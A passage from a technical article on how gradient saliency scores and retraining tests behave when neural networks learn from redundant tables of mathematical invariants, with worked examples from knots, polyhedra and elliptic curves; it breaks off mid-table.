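People can exploit this freedom deliberately. Anders and colleagues describe a bank whose loan classifier gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds a third feature, tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income, and adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax), which is always zero, to the class score. Every applicant gets the same decision as before, but the weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax. Anders and colleagues also retrained image classifiers to make their saliency maps show the number 42. The new networks' accuracy differed from the originals' by about 0.2%.

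Deliberate manipulation is not a concern with a table of knots, so the effect of ordinary training matters more. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured this in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, using artificial images of handwritten digits. A generative model had produced each image from 10 numbers, so they knew the 10 directions, out of 1,024, in which the data could vary at each image. They projected the gradient onto those directions and divided the length of the projection by the length of the whole gradient. A random vector would score about 0.1, and a gradient lying entirely in those directions would score 1. The average for a network with over 99% test accuracy was 0.31, so roughly nine-tenths of a typical gradient's squared length lay in directions in which no image varied.

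More training did not fix this, because the fraction rose quickly in the first steps and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. Bordt and colleagues also construct a classification problem in which the classifier with the widest margin between the classes makes no test errors, even though its gradient is perpendicular to the data for almost half the examples.

A table of a dozen invariants with a few relations among them leaves much less of the gradient unconstrained than 1,024 pixels do, which gives somewhat more reason to trust the knot chart. But for the polyhedra, one relation between two features was enough to scramble the ranking.

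### The real and imaginary parts of μ

*KAN* ranks the real part of μ first but describes the 2021 saliency chart as favouring the imaginary part. In *KAN*'s own network, the imaginary part and λ had only a slight effect. The paper suggests that the disagreement may come from "subtle algorithmic choices" and reports some further tests.

| Features used | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Re μ, Im μ and λ | 78.2% |
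| Re μ and λ, in a fitted formula | 77.8% |
| Re μ alone | 65.0% |
| Im μ alone | 43.8% |

So the real part is the better predictor on its own, which makes sense because only the real part changes sign when the knot is reflected. The 2021 chart may still be right, because the two rankings measure different things. *KAN* scores a feature by the size of the function the network applies to it. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Thermoelectric Materials Design* (2025) similarly contrasts gradients with a related score that depends on the whole shape of the learned functions.

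The natural slope shows how both rankings could be right. For the stevedore knot, its derivatives are about 0.8 with respect to the real part of μ and −2.4 with respect to the imaginary part. For 12a52, they are about −10.5 and 10.0. Even in a network that had learned the slope perfectly, the imaginary part could therefore have a higher saliency score than the real part, although the real part alone predicts the signature far better. The scores would depend on which knots were averaged and how the features were scaled.

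The related features add another possible reason. One of the 17 inputs in *KAN* was the volume $V_c$ of the cusp, which is half the area of its torus, so $V_c = \tfrac12\lambda\,\mathrm{Im}\,\mu$. With $a$ for the real part of μ, the slope is therefore also

$$\frac{\lambda a}{a^2 + 4V_c^2/\lambda^2}.$$

This version has the same value as the other for every knot, but its derivative with respect to the imaginary part is zero. A network that takes the cusp volume as an input can use either version or any mixture of the two. There also seems to be an approximate relation, since the formula without the imaginary part loses only 0.4 percentage points even when the cusp volume is absent.

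*KAN 2.0* (2024), a follow-up, calls the size-based measure potentially problematic because it uses only local information. On a function that treats four variables alike, the measure ranked two of them above the other two. This flaw probably doesn't explain the ranking of μ, because all 17 inputs fed the same hidden unit and everything after that unit affected them equally. Computing gradients and size-based scores for both kinds of network on the same knots would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measure and how much from the function learned.

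### The same traces in two encodings

Elliptic curve invariants are far more redundant than knot invariants. In *Learning Euler Factors of Elliptic Curves* (2025), Babei, Charton and colleagues trained networks to predict one Frobenius trace from others. Assuming a form of the Riemann hypothesis, Serre proved that if two curves without complex multiplication (a special symmetry) are not isogenous, meaning that their traces are not all the same, then their traces differ at some fairly small prime. If the conductor is bounded, a long enough list of traces therefore determines all the others. Many different lists do so, although nobody knows an efficient way to compute the missing traces.

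In one task, Babei and colleagues used two encodings to test whether the network could predict if $a_{97}$ was even or odd from the traces at the other 24 primes below 100. The last column of the table gives the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, and accounts for one answer being more common than the other.

| Encoding of $a_q$ | Curves | Accuracy | Correlation |
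|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 2,000,000, not balanced | 86.9% | 0.65 |
| $a_q/\sqrt q$ | 1,000,000, balanced, conductor from $10^5$ to $10^6$ | about 86% | 0.75 |

The small primes seemed not to matter with the one-hot encoding, but the small and middle primes seemed to matter most with the scaled traces. Babei and colleagues suspect that the encoding caused the difference. They may well be right, but the two runs also used different samples of curves, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the encoding.

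The encoding could plausibly have this effect if the network relies on whether $a_q$ is odd, as patterns in their other networks suggest. With a one-hot encoding, the network can give odd values one weight and even values another. With a single number, it has to learn a function that alternates between neighbouring values. The trace $a_2$ has five possible values, so the function needs four switches, whereas $a_{89}$ runs from −18 to 18 and needs 36. Functions that alternate so often are hard to learn by gradient descent, so the network would tend to use the small primes instead. The saliency would then shift in the direction observed even though the arithmetic of the curves is the same.

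One-hot encoding also creates relations among the inputs. The inputs for each trace always add up to 1, so adding the same constant to all of their derivatives would not change any prediction. This constant can be chosen separately for each of the 24 traces. The one-hot runs penalised large weights, which tends to keep the constants small, but that is due to the training method and has nothing to do with elliptic curves.

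Adding an input can also change the saliency ranking. When Babei and colleagues gave a network the conductor and the root number (a sign, 1 or −1, attached to the curve's L-function) along with the scaled traces, the conductor had the highest saliency and the root number scored about the same as a typical prime. They describe their findings on which primes matter as conflicting. They also retrained without some of the primes, which tests more directly whether those primes matter.

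### A hundred columns made from one

He, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Vision and Converse Theorems*, made the redundancy extreme on purpose. They turned each elliptic curve into a square image with one row per prime and one column per *Dirichlet character*. A character χ is a function that repeats with a fixed period, respects multiplication, and takes each whole number either to 0 or to a complex number of absolute value 1. The pixel in row $p$ and column χ holds the real and imaginary parts of the "twisted" trace,

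$$X_{p,\chi} + iY_{p,\chi} = \chi(p)\,\frac{a_p}{2\sqrt p}.$$

The first column holds the ordinary traces, because χ is always 1 there. Since χ(p) is the same for every curve, each of the other columns is the first one multiplied entry by entry by known numbers. An image with 100 rows and 100 columns gives the network 20,000 inputs, all computed from 100 traces.

For a network $f$, changing one normalised trace changes a whole row of the image at once, and the effect on the output is

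$$\sum_\chi\left(\mathrm{Re}\,\chi(p)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial X_{p,\chi}} + \mathrm{Im}\,\chi(p)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial Y_{p,\chi}}\right).$$

The images can determine this sum but not its individual terms. One network could put the whole sum into the first column and another could spread it over all hundred columns, and both would make the same predictions.

He and colleagues trained nearly the same convolutional network for two tasks. The first was to distinguish 64,687 real curves from 500,000 random sequences with the same distribution of values. The idea came from Weil's converse theorem, which identifies sequences that come from modular forms by how their twisted versions behave. The network reached about 80% on the F1 score, which balances missed curves against false alarms, and did better than a one-dimensional network that had only the traces. Its saliency was spread over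 many columns, with streaks along certain primes. In the second task, the network predicted the rank with accuracy approaching 100%, and its saliency map had a bright vertical line along the first column.

The paper interprets the line to mean that the network "understands the redundancy" and has learned to use one column. The claim about the column fairly describes where the trained network is sensitive. But the map cannot show that the untwisted traces matter more for the rank than the twisted ones, because the twisted traces are the same numbers in another form. According to the abstract, the network predicts the rank by factoring through the untwisted traces, but every function of these images does that, whatever its saliency map looks like.

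The network's architecture may explain the line's position. A convolutional network slides small sets of weights over the image, and in the first column these can add up neighbouring traces directly. In the other columns they would have to undo multiplication by χ(p), which varies irregularly from one prime to the next. Deleting the first column and retraining would test this explanation. The remaining columns would still contain the information, so a flexible enough network should again predict the rank almost perfectly, with its saliency somewhere else.

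The first task shows that redundant inputs can be useful. The twisted columns added no information about a curve, yet the network did better with them than without them, presumably because they made the relevant pattern easier to learn.

### What can be done about it

For mathematicians, the simplest remedy is often to change the sampling distribution. The relation $3V = 2E$ holds only because of which polyhedra were sampled. A square pyramid has 5 vertices, 8 edges and 5 faces, while $V/2 + 2$ gives 4.5 and $E/3 + 2$ gives about 4.67. Adding pyramids to the data leaves Euler's formula as the only linear formula that fits. Changing the sample doesn't help when the relation is a theorem. No knot violates the relation between the cusp volume, λ and the imaginary part of μ, so adding knots can't remove it from the data.

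Another option is to treat related features as a group. First someone has to find the relations, and *KAN* has a method for this. It shuffles each column of the table separately, so that the values no longer belong together, and trains a network to tell real rows from shuffled ones. On the knot data, 200 such networks fell into three clusters. One was the signature relation, another linked the cusp volume to the two translations, and the last linked the injectivity radius to the length of a short geodesic. (The paper prints the second relation with the real part of μ, though the area depends on the imaginary part.)

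Once the groups are known, the features in each group must be changed together, as they change in real objects. For the polyhedra, all four formulas then give one extra face for every two vertices and three edges, whereas adding up the absolute scores within the group would give 2, 1/2, 1/3 and 5/13. However, a group's score doesn't show which member to put in a formula, and in the knot table, nearly all the measurements of the cusp would end up in one group.

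Anders and colleagues propose projecting the gradient onto the directions in which the data vary. All networks that agree on the data then have the same projected gradient. For the four formulas, it is always (2/13, 3/13). They estimate these directions, when the relations are unknown, from each example's nearest neighbours or from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress the data and reconstruct it. The autoencoder method took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for a standard set of small colour photographs. A dozen invariants would need far less computation. If the relation is known, one can skip the estimation and subtract the part of the gradient that points along $\nabla g$.

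The projection makes the answer unique but not meaningful. The coefficients (2/13, 3/13) are no closer to Euler's formula than the others, and standardising the features first changes them to (1/4, 1/6), because which directions are perpendicular depends on the units. The projection also needs data that vary smoothly, which one-hot inputs do not. Bordt and colleagues also point out that a good explanation must lie along the data, but that this is not sufficient, since a random vector along the data would meet this condition and have nothing to do with the network.

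Adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs altered slightly to increase its loss, can also push gradients towards the data. It raised the average fraction on the digit images from 0.31 to 0.68. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) explains that a gradient lies along the data exactly when the network is insensitive to changes leading away from the data. For invariants, adversarial training would be another case where the training method determines which correct formula the network learns.

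The remaining approach is to train many equally accurate networks and see which scores they share. New random seeds alone may not produce enough variety, so *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (2019) trains models together with a penalty for having similar gradients. The paper points out that models can avoid this penalty and still make the same predictions on the data. For example, $V/2+2$ and $E/3+2$ have perpendicular gradients, and so count as completely different, but they make the same prediction for every polyhedron in the sample. The paper suggests comparing only the parts of the gradients that lie along the data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) instead penalises each model for any part of its gradient that points away from the data.

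Saliency scores from a collection of models also need careful interpretation when the relation between features is exact. The number of vertices has a score of zero in one correct formula for the number of faces, and the number of edges has a score of zero in another. Keeping only the features that every accurate model uses would discard both, leaving nothing from which to calculate it.

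## Testing a few features by retraining on them alone

For polyhedra with three edges at every vertex, gradient saliency can rank the vertex count above the edge count in one accurate model and below it in another. Deleting either count from the data and retraining shows that the other alone is enough to predict the number of faces.

Subset retraining doesn't use gradients, so ripples and saturated steps can't distort it the way they distort a saliency chart. The saliency scores are used only to choose which columns to try first, as they were by Davies and colleagues. A guide is useful because 12 features have 4,095 non-empty subsets and 24 have almost 17 million.

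### Sufficient subsets and necessary features

Let $F$ be the set of all features, and let $A(S)$ be the test accuracy of a network trained only on the features in $S$. For a chosen tolerance ε, $S$ is a *sufficient subset* if

$$A(S) \ge A(F) - \varepsilon,$$

and feature $i$ is a *necessary feature* if

$$A(F\setminus\{i\}) < A(F) - \varepsilon.$$

A *keep-only* run trains on $S$ alone to test whether it is sufficient, while a *drop-one* run leaves out a single feature to test whether that feature is necessary. The tolerance has to be larger than the noise. With 10,000 test knots and a true accuracy of 78%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, so two equally good networks tested on different knots can differ by a percentage point by chance. Random seeds add further variation.

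Two artificial problems show how differently the definitions can behave. In the first, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are copies of one random bit, which is also the target. In the second, they are independent random bits, and the target is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

| Features used | Accuracy, two copies | Accuracy, exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| $x_1$ only | 100% | 50% |
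| $x_2$ only | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

If two features are copies of each other, either is sufficient alone and neither is necessary, so retraining with one feature dropped won't show that they matter. Retraining on one feature at a time won't help when the label is the exclusive-or of two features, because both are necessary but neither is useful alone.

Both tests fail when the problems occur together. For example, a table might contain two copies of each of two independent bits, with the exclusive-or of the bits as the target. No feature helps alone and none is necessary, yet the four together predict the target perfectly. The smallest sufficient subsets contain one copy of each bit, so there are four of them. Removing features one at a time and retraining after each removal will find one of these subsets, because once one copy is gone, the other becomes necessary. The order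 of removal determines which subset it finds.

If extra features never lowered the accuracy, a feature would be necessary exactly when every sufficient subset contained it. In real networks, however, extra features can lower the accuracy, because useless features make overfitting easier.

### Masking features in the fixed network

Keeping the trained network and replacing a feature with a constant, usually its mean, takes less computation than retraining. This test, called *masking*, measures what that particular network uses, whereas retraining measures what information the data contain.

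Masking and retraining can give different answers for the polyhedra. Suppose the network has learned $E - V + 2$ and the mean number of vertices is 8. A dodecahedron has 20 vertices, 30 edges and 12 faces. Masking the vertices replaces 20 with 8, so the network predicts 30 − 8 + 2 = 24 faces. A network retrained on edges alone can learn $E/3 + 2$ and predict 12. If the original network had learned $E/3 + 2$, masking the vertices would not have changed its prediction.

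The masked input also doesn't describe a possible polyhedron, since one with 8 vertices can have at most 18 edges. The training data included nothing like it, so the network's error reflects both the missing feature and the unfamiliar input.

With photographs, this second effect can be large. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in the ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on the damaged photographs reached 63.5%, so most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, but the original network could not use it.

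Hooker and colleagues also built a linear example with 16 features, of which only the first four depend on the label. All 16 contain a shared noise term about ten times as strong as the signal. Masking the other twelve quickly lowered the accuracy of a fitted least-squares model, but when the model was retrained, accuracy did not fall until informative features were masked.

The fitted model does use the other twelve features, because they contain the shared noise and help the model subtract it from the informative four. Hooker and colleagues count the masking result as a failure, but it is right about that model. The retraining result is right about the data, which is what mathematicians usually want to know about, since the network is only a means of finding a relation.

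### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues used retraining in ROAR (remove and retrain), a benchmark for attribution methods. For every photograph, they ranked the pixels by attribution score and replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. They did this in both the training and test sets, then trained five new networks from random starting parameters. A good ranking should make accuracy fall faster than a random ranking. On three collections of photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random.

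KAR (keep and retrain), the counterpart to ROAR (remove and retrain), keeps the top-ranked pixels, replaces the rest, and retrains the network. All the methods scored about the same on it, perhaps because retraining on a random tenth of the pixels is enough for 63.5% accuracy.

Sarpong and Commey consider ROAR one of the more defensible tests of an attribution method, because it controls for the change in distribution. But ROAR removes different pixels from each photograph, so the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) finds that this leak of class information is significant for popular attribution methods on real data.

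The same could happen with knots. Suppose λ had the highest score for every knot with positive signature and the real part of μ had it for every other knot. If someone replaced each knot's top feature with that feature's mean, a retrained network could predict the sign of the signature from which column had been replaced. The 2022 paper fills the gaps with a noisy interpolation, which, according to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), works only for images. For a table of invariants, deleting the same column for every object avoids this leak. Using the mean to fill in injectivity radii that SnapPy failed to compute could bring the leak back, because a network might distinguish those knots from the rest.

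An attribution method can also score well on ROAR without reflecting the network it is supposed to explain. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives an example with two independent random bits, where the label is the first bit. An attribution method selects the first bit for half the models and the second for the rest. When ROAR removes the second bit, the first still gives the label, so the method scores badly. A procedure that ignores the model and always selects the first bit gets a perfect score.

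Song and colleagues then blurred real attribution maps. Blurring cannot add information about the network, yet the ROAR scores improved in 150 of 162 comparisons. The shape of the removed region also strongly affects accuracy. With 90% of each bird photograph removed, retrained networks reached 62% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered at random and 5% when they formed a single random rectangle. This is a serious fault in a benchmark for explanations, but it matters less for finding which columns of a table contain the answer.

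In the most recent criticism, *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) point out that ROAR assumes the network uses every informative feature. If the data contain two copies of a feature and the network ignores one, a correct attribution gives the ignored copy a low score. That copy then stays in the data, the retrained network uses it, and the correct attribution looks bad.

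They also identify a problem with methods that give negative scores to pixels that count against the predicted class, as many do. Removing the highest-scoring pixels first leaves these pixels for last. The table gives their results for handwritten digits after retraining on a tenth of each image. With the whole image, the network's accuracy was 99.0%.

| Ranking | Highest-scoring tenth kept | Lowest-scoring tenth kept |
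|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.6% | 78.6% |
| Gradient, signed | 94.4% | 88.9% |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 99.0% | 97.0% |

The lowest-scoring tenth of pixels is far more useful than a random tenth. In one example, the strongly negative pixels of a 7 form a rough 1. A retrained network can learn that this shape belongs to a 7, because the same procedure erases the strokes of real 1s. Some of the accuracy in both columns may also come from the shape of the masks.

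Cai and colleagues recommend either keeping the top-ranked features instead of removing them, or ranking features by absolute value. They also suggest retraining only the network's last layer on part of the data, which was about 100 times faster. Part of their case for the keep-only test is that it ranks integrated gradients first, as theory leads them to expect. This is somewhat circular, because the test is meant to check such expectations. Their objection about ignored copies is sound and also applies to tables of invariants. The sign problem does not arise for averaged saliency, which uses absolute values.

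### A case with a known formula

Retraining would be easier to judge on a problem whose answer is already known. *Machine Learning Approaches to the Shafarevich-Tate Group of Elliptic Curves* (Babei, Banwait and colleagues, 2024) comes close to providing one. The Tate–Shafarevich group of an elliptic curve measures how badly a certain method for finding rational points fails, since equations can have solutions modulo every prime and over the real numbers without having a rational solution. Nobody has proved that the group is always finite, but if it is, its order is a square.

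A more precise form of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture gives the order $s$ as

$$s = \frac{L\,T^2}{\Omega\,R\,C}.$$

Here $L$ is the *special value*, the first non-zero coefficient in the expansion of the L-function at 1, and $T$ is the *torsion*, the number of rational points of finite order. The *real period* Ω is an integral over the curve's real points. The *regulator* $R$ measures the size of the independent points of infinite order and equals 1 if the rank is 0. The *Tamagawa product* $C$ is a product of positive whole numbers, one for each bad prime.

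The database that supplied the curves computes $s$ from this formula, so the formula fits the data by construction. As Babei, Banwait and colleagues say, their results are therefore not evidence for the conjecture. The results are still a good test of the method.

The first task was to tell curves with $s = 4$ from curves with $s = 9$. There were 50,428 of each, with conductor up to 500,000, and a fifth of them formed the test set. Other researchers had earlier tried this with 500 Frobenius traces and reached a precision of at most 0.6. Traces alone cannot determine $s$, because some curves have identical traces but different values of $s$. The five features in the formula gave the following accuracies.

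| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the raw features | 64% |
| Logistic regression on their logarithms | 100% |
| Boosted decision trees | 98% |

Logistic regression compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. Taking logarithms turns the formula into such a sum:

$$\log s = \log L + 2\log T - \log\Omega - \log R - \log C.$$

A threshold at log 6 then separates the two classes perfectly. The data contain the same information either way, so 64% was a limit of the model.

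The researchers then removed each feature in turn. This hardly changed the performance of logistic regression on the raw features. By the definition above, none of the five was necessary, but only because the full model already performed poorly. When logistic regression used the logarithms instead, removing any feature except the regulator caused a large drop in performance. For the trees and a small neural network, the special value and the real period mattered most, followed by the Tamagawa product, with torsion and the regulator last.

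The regulator places low because its column is nearly constant: 92.6% of the curves in this dataset have rank 0, so their regulator is 1. A classifier for these curves can therefore mostly do without the regulator, even though it is a necessary part of the formula.

The formula also suggests why trees and networks did not need torsion but logistic regression did. Without $T$, the other four features still determine $s/T^2$. This is 4 or 9 for $T = 1$, 1 or 2.25 for $T = 2$, and about 0.44 or 1 for $T = 3$. Only the value 1 is ambiguous, because it occurs in both classes. A tree can learn which values go with which class, but logistic regression has a single threshold, which cannot separate classes that alternate along the scale. The special value and the real period vary continuously, so a model cannot make up for their loss in the same way.

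Adding the first 100 traces made little difference unless the special value was missing. Then they helped, as one would expect, since all the traces together determine the L-function. So whether a feature is necessary also depends on the other features in the table.

For the second task, the researchers used only curves of positive rank, 18,710 with $s = 1$ and 18,710 with $s = 4$. The real period was still among the most useful features, but the Tamagawa product now mattered a great deal and the special value mattered least. They describe the reason for this change as mysterious.

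Part of the difference between the tasks may be due to the classes, which changed along with the rank. (The database had only 1,462 curves of positive rank with $s = 9$.) Without the Tamagawa product, the remaining features determine $sC$. In the first task this is $4C$ or $9C$, and if $C$ is at most 8, no value occurs in both classes. In the second task it is $C$ or $4C$, and a curve with $s = 1$ and $C = 4$ has the same value as one with $s = 4$ and $C = 1$. The Tamagawa product would therefore be harder to replace in the second task even if the rank made no difference. Repeating the second task on curves of rank 0 would separate the two effects.

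### Leaving out three primes at a time

Two of the same researchers, Babei and Huang, were on the team that predicted Frobenius traces from other traces. That team also ran a retraining test, in which they predicted whether $a_{97}$ was even or odd from the traces at the smaller primes, leaving out three primes at a time.

| Primes left out | Best test correlation |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 | 0.826 |
| 13, 17, 19 | 0.787 |
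| 31, 37, 41 | 0.785 |
| 43, 53, 71 | 0.785 |
| 79, 83, 89 | 0.766 |

On balanced data, these correlations correspond to accuracies between 88.3% and 91.3%. Leaving out the smallest primes lowered accuracy the least, and leaving out the largest lowered it the most. This agrees with the saliency plot for the one-hot encoding, where the small primes seemed not to matter.

However, the plot came from a feed-forward network, and the retraining runs used transformers, which process the traces as a sequence and learn which positions to combine. The feed-forward network had a correlation of 0.65 with all 24 primes, while every transformer did better with only 21. The transformers must have learned something the feed-forward network missed, so the runs do not directly test the saliency ranking. The table also lacks a run on the same balanced data with all 24 primes, so we can't tell how much each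 exclusion reduced performance. The three middle results are too close to rank.

The small primes may have mattered little because many curves in the dataset have bad reduction at them. Of the dataset's roughly 3.6 million classes of curves with conductor below a million, about 80% have bad reduction at 2 and 66% at 3, compared with about 1% at 97. The trace at a bad prime only reflects how the curve degenerates, so its parity is probably of little use for predicting the parity of $a_{97}$. Repeating the first exclusion on curves with good reduction at 2, 3 and 5 would show whether the small primes matter for those curves.

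### What a matched accuracy leaves open

A network retrained on a few features may match the accuracy of the network trained on all of them but be right about different knots. If each network is right on 78% of the knots, both could be right on as few as 56%.

In the Tate–Shafarevich study, Babei, Banwait and colleagues trained boosted trees to predict the square root of $s$ for all curves with conductor up to 500,000, about 90% of which have $s = 1$. They compared the five features with two alternatives and tested the models on curves with prime conductors between 500,000 and 300 million.

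| Features | Accuracy | Correlation | Accuracy, large conductors | Correlation, large conductors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Rank instead of regulator | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Neither | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.22 |

The regulator was a much better predictor than the rank when the researchers trained separate models on curves of positive rank. The two performed about equally well overall because many of the curves have rank 0, for which knowing the rank is the same as knowing the regulator. Anyone who had tried only the second set of features would have found a sufficient subset and put the wrong quantity in the formula. Accuracy can also be a poor measure here. The last row has an accuracy of 0.91, but always answering 1 is right about 90% of the time.

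With a limited training budget, a subset of features may fall short only because the network trained too briefly or received the features in a form it couldn't easily use, as with the raw features in logistic regression. If the full model performs worse than its inputs allow, a subset can match it without being sufficient. The three cusp measurements matched the accuracy of the original knot network but were 3.4 points less accurate than the Kolmogorov–Arnold network with all 17 inputs. Compared with that stronger model, they are sufficient only if a loss of at least 3.4 points is acceptable.

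### A protocol for tables of invariants

A test is convincing only if researchers choose the subset and the tolerance before they look at the test accuracy. If all 220 triples of knot features were equally good and their errors on 10,000 test knots were independent, the highest-scoring one would still look about a percentage point better than it was. The same bias affects the small network in the Tate–Shafarevich study and the transformers above. Their recorded figures are the best test results seen during training, so they are probably slightly too high. Using a validation set to decide when to stop training would avoid this.

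The accuracy from training on the top three features then needs baselines. Training on twenty random triples shows how well any three features would do, and training on the three lowest-ranked features shows whether the ranking has any value. Training on the other nine features is also useful. If those nine match the full accuracy too, both sets contain the information needed to reach it, and the search for a formula need not be limited to the top three.

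The full set, the top three, the bottom three and the remaining nine should each be trained with at least five random seeds, using the same training and test splits. One run for each random triple is enough for a first look. This makes 40 runs, which would take about two weeks on a single graphics processor if each takes eight hours.

Comparing the full and subset networks' predictions object by object takes no further training. Some disagreement is normal, and the disagreement between two full networks trained with different seeds provides a baseline. If those two disagree on 5% of the knots, but the full and subset networks disagree on 15%, the subset is not a substitute for the full set of features, even if the accuracies are equal. The objects on which the full and subset networks disagree are a good place to look for the missing feature, particularly if they share a property such as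 positive rank.

Finally, the comparison needs objects from a new distribution, since a subset of features can be sufficient for one sample but not for another. One can test the existing networks on the new objects, as in the columns for large conductors above, or retrain on them to see whether the same features are still sufficient. For knots, the twisted braids would be an obvious choice for both tests.

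In 2024, Elkies and Klagsbrun discovered an elliptic curve that has rank 29 if a generalised Riemann hypothesis holds. Computing its special value would take about 4 × 10⁷⁴ terms, so Babei, Banwait and colleagues trained a model without the special value, and it predicted that the curve's Tate–Shafarevich group has order 1. On ordinary test curves, the model had an accuracy of 90.5% and a correlation of 0.36, not much better than always answering 1. The prediction may be correct, but the test accuracy is weak evidence for it because this curve is so unlike those in the database.

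## When saliency scores can be read as the weights of a formula

Retraining can show that a few features are enough to predict the answer, but not how to combine them. The simplest combination is a linear rule, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results to a constant:

$$S(\mathbf{x}) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i.$$

The derivative of a linear rule with respect to $x_i$ is $w_i$ at every example, so the rule's saliency scores are its weights. A neural network may be close enough to linear for its saliency scores to serve as approximate weights.

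*Murmurations of Elliptic Curves* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives a linear rule with explicit weights. The rule, found by logistic regression, separates elliptic curves of rank 0 or 1 from curves of higher rank using only the traces at the first ten primes. It correctly classified about 95% of curves with conductor from 10,000 to 20,000. Six of the ten weights are below.

| Prime $p$ | Weight of $a_p$ | $\log p/p$ | Ratio |
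|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.12 | 0.347 | −3.2 |
| 3 | −1.13 | 0.366 | −3.1 |
| 7 | −0.88 | 0.278 | −3.2 |
| 13 | −0.51 | 0.197 | −2.6 |
| 19 | −0.35 | 0.155 | −2.3 |
| 29 | −0.19 | 0.116 | −1.7 |

The constant is −5.63. For the curve $y^2 = x^3 + x^2 - 436x - 336$, which has rank 2, the rule gives a score of 3.65, or a 97.5% probability that the rank is at least 2. The fitted weights are nearly proportional to $\log p/p$ for the smallest primes, then shrink faster than $\log p/p$ for larger ones. Number theorists had used $\log p/p$ to estimate ranks long before anyone fitted weights to this dataset.

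### Mestre–Nagao sums

Curves of higher rank tend to have more points modulo $p$, and therefore more negative traces. According to the original form of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, the product of $(p+1-a_p)/p$ over the good primes up to $B$ grows like a constant times $(\log B)^r$, where $r$ is the rank. Mestre, and later Nagao, used this idea to estimate the rank from finitely many traces. One of the resulting *Mestre–Nagao sums* is

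$$S_0(B) = \frac{1}{\log B}\sum_{\substack{p\le B\\ p\text{ good}}}\frac{\log p}{p}\,a_p.$$

If the Riemann hypothesis holds for the curve's L-function and $S_0(B)$ has a limit as $B$ grows, that limit is $-r + \tfrac12$, where $r$ is now the analytic rank. The sum should therefore approach 0.5 for rank 0, −0.5 for rank 1 and −1.5 for rank 2, but it can converge slowly. For normalised traces, the weights are proportional to $\log p/\sqrt p$, which is largest at $p = 7$ and about one eighth of that at $p = 9{,}973$.

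*Ranks of Elliptic Curves and Deep Neural Networks* (Kazalicki and Vlah, 2022) compares several such sums with a convolutional network. On curves from a public database, using primes below 10,000, the best single sum misclassified 8.1% of the test curves and the network 0.25%. On curves with much larger conductors, between $10^{29}$ and $10^{30}$, the best sum did slightly better than the network, with a Matthews correlation of 0.33 against 0.30. At least for the smaller conductors, the network had evidently learned something that no single sum contains.

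### Murmurations

One candidate is a pattern that He and colleagues found with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the features that varies most across a dataset, without using the labels. They applied it to the first 1,000 traces of each of 8,600 curves, half of rank 0 and half of rank 1, with conductors between 7,500 and 10,000. This sum separated the two ranks fairly well, and its weights formed a smooth, decaying wave when plotted against the primes.

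This led them to average the traces themselves. For each prime, they computed

$$f_r(p) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_r|}\sum_{E\in\mathcal{E}_r} a_p(E),$$

where $\mathcal{E}_r$ is the set of curves in the conductor range with rank $r$. For rank 0, the average is positive at first, with the strongest bias near $p = 397$. It returns to zero near 1,151, is most negative near 1,787 and returns to zero again near 2,731. The averages for rank 1 are close to a mirror image. These waves are called *murmurations*, like the flocks of starlings.

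The wave's frequency depends on the conductor $N$. Andrew Sutherland observed that the wave keeps its shape when $p$ and $N$ grow in proportion, so the pattern is a function of $p/N$. Averaging over a wide range of conductors therefore blurs the pattern. *Murmurations: a case study in AI-assisted mathematics* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the discoverers' own account, describes the key step as choosing how to represent and average the data, not training a complex model.

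Mathematicians have since proved related results, but not for the averages in the original plots. Douglas and Lee recount that Nina Zubrilina, a student of Peter Sarnak, proved a formula for modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions of a complex variable. Every elliptic curve over the rationals shares its L-function with a modular form, but the forms that correspond to elliptic curves are only a thin subset of all modular forms. *Universal murmuration and Hecke augmentation* (2026) cites further papers on Dirichlet characters and on Maass forms, which are relatives of modular forms.

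*Murmurations and ratios conjectures* (Cowan, 2024) derives a formula for elliptic curves, assuming several unproved conjectures. Will Sawin and Sutherland proved a partial result without such assumptions. Both order the curves by height, which measures the size of the coefficients, instead of by conductor. The Sawin–Sutherland theorem averages over whole numbers with no small prime factors, and the version for primes is still a conjecture. *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* (Kumar, 2026) shows that a simpler version of the theorem, which uses all whole numbers, still holds when averaging over much shorter intervals. *BSD Invariants and Murmurations of Elliptic Curves* (2026) compares Sawin and Sutherland's prediction for curves of prime conductor with data.

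### Both patterns in one network

Bieri and colleagues tracked murmurations and Mestre–Nagao weights during training. They trained a separate network on curves from each of four conductor ranges, first with the traces at the 1,229 primes below 10,000 and then with the traces at all primes up to the top of the range.

| Conductors | Curves | Accuracy, primes up to 10⁴ | Number of primes up to the top of the range | Accuracy with those primes |
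|---|---|---|---|---|
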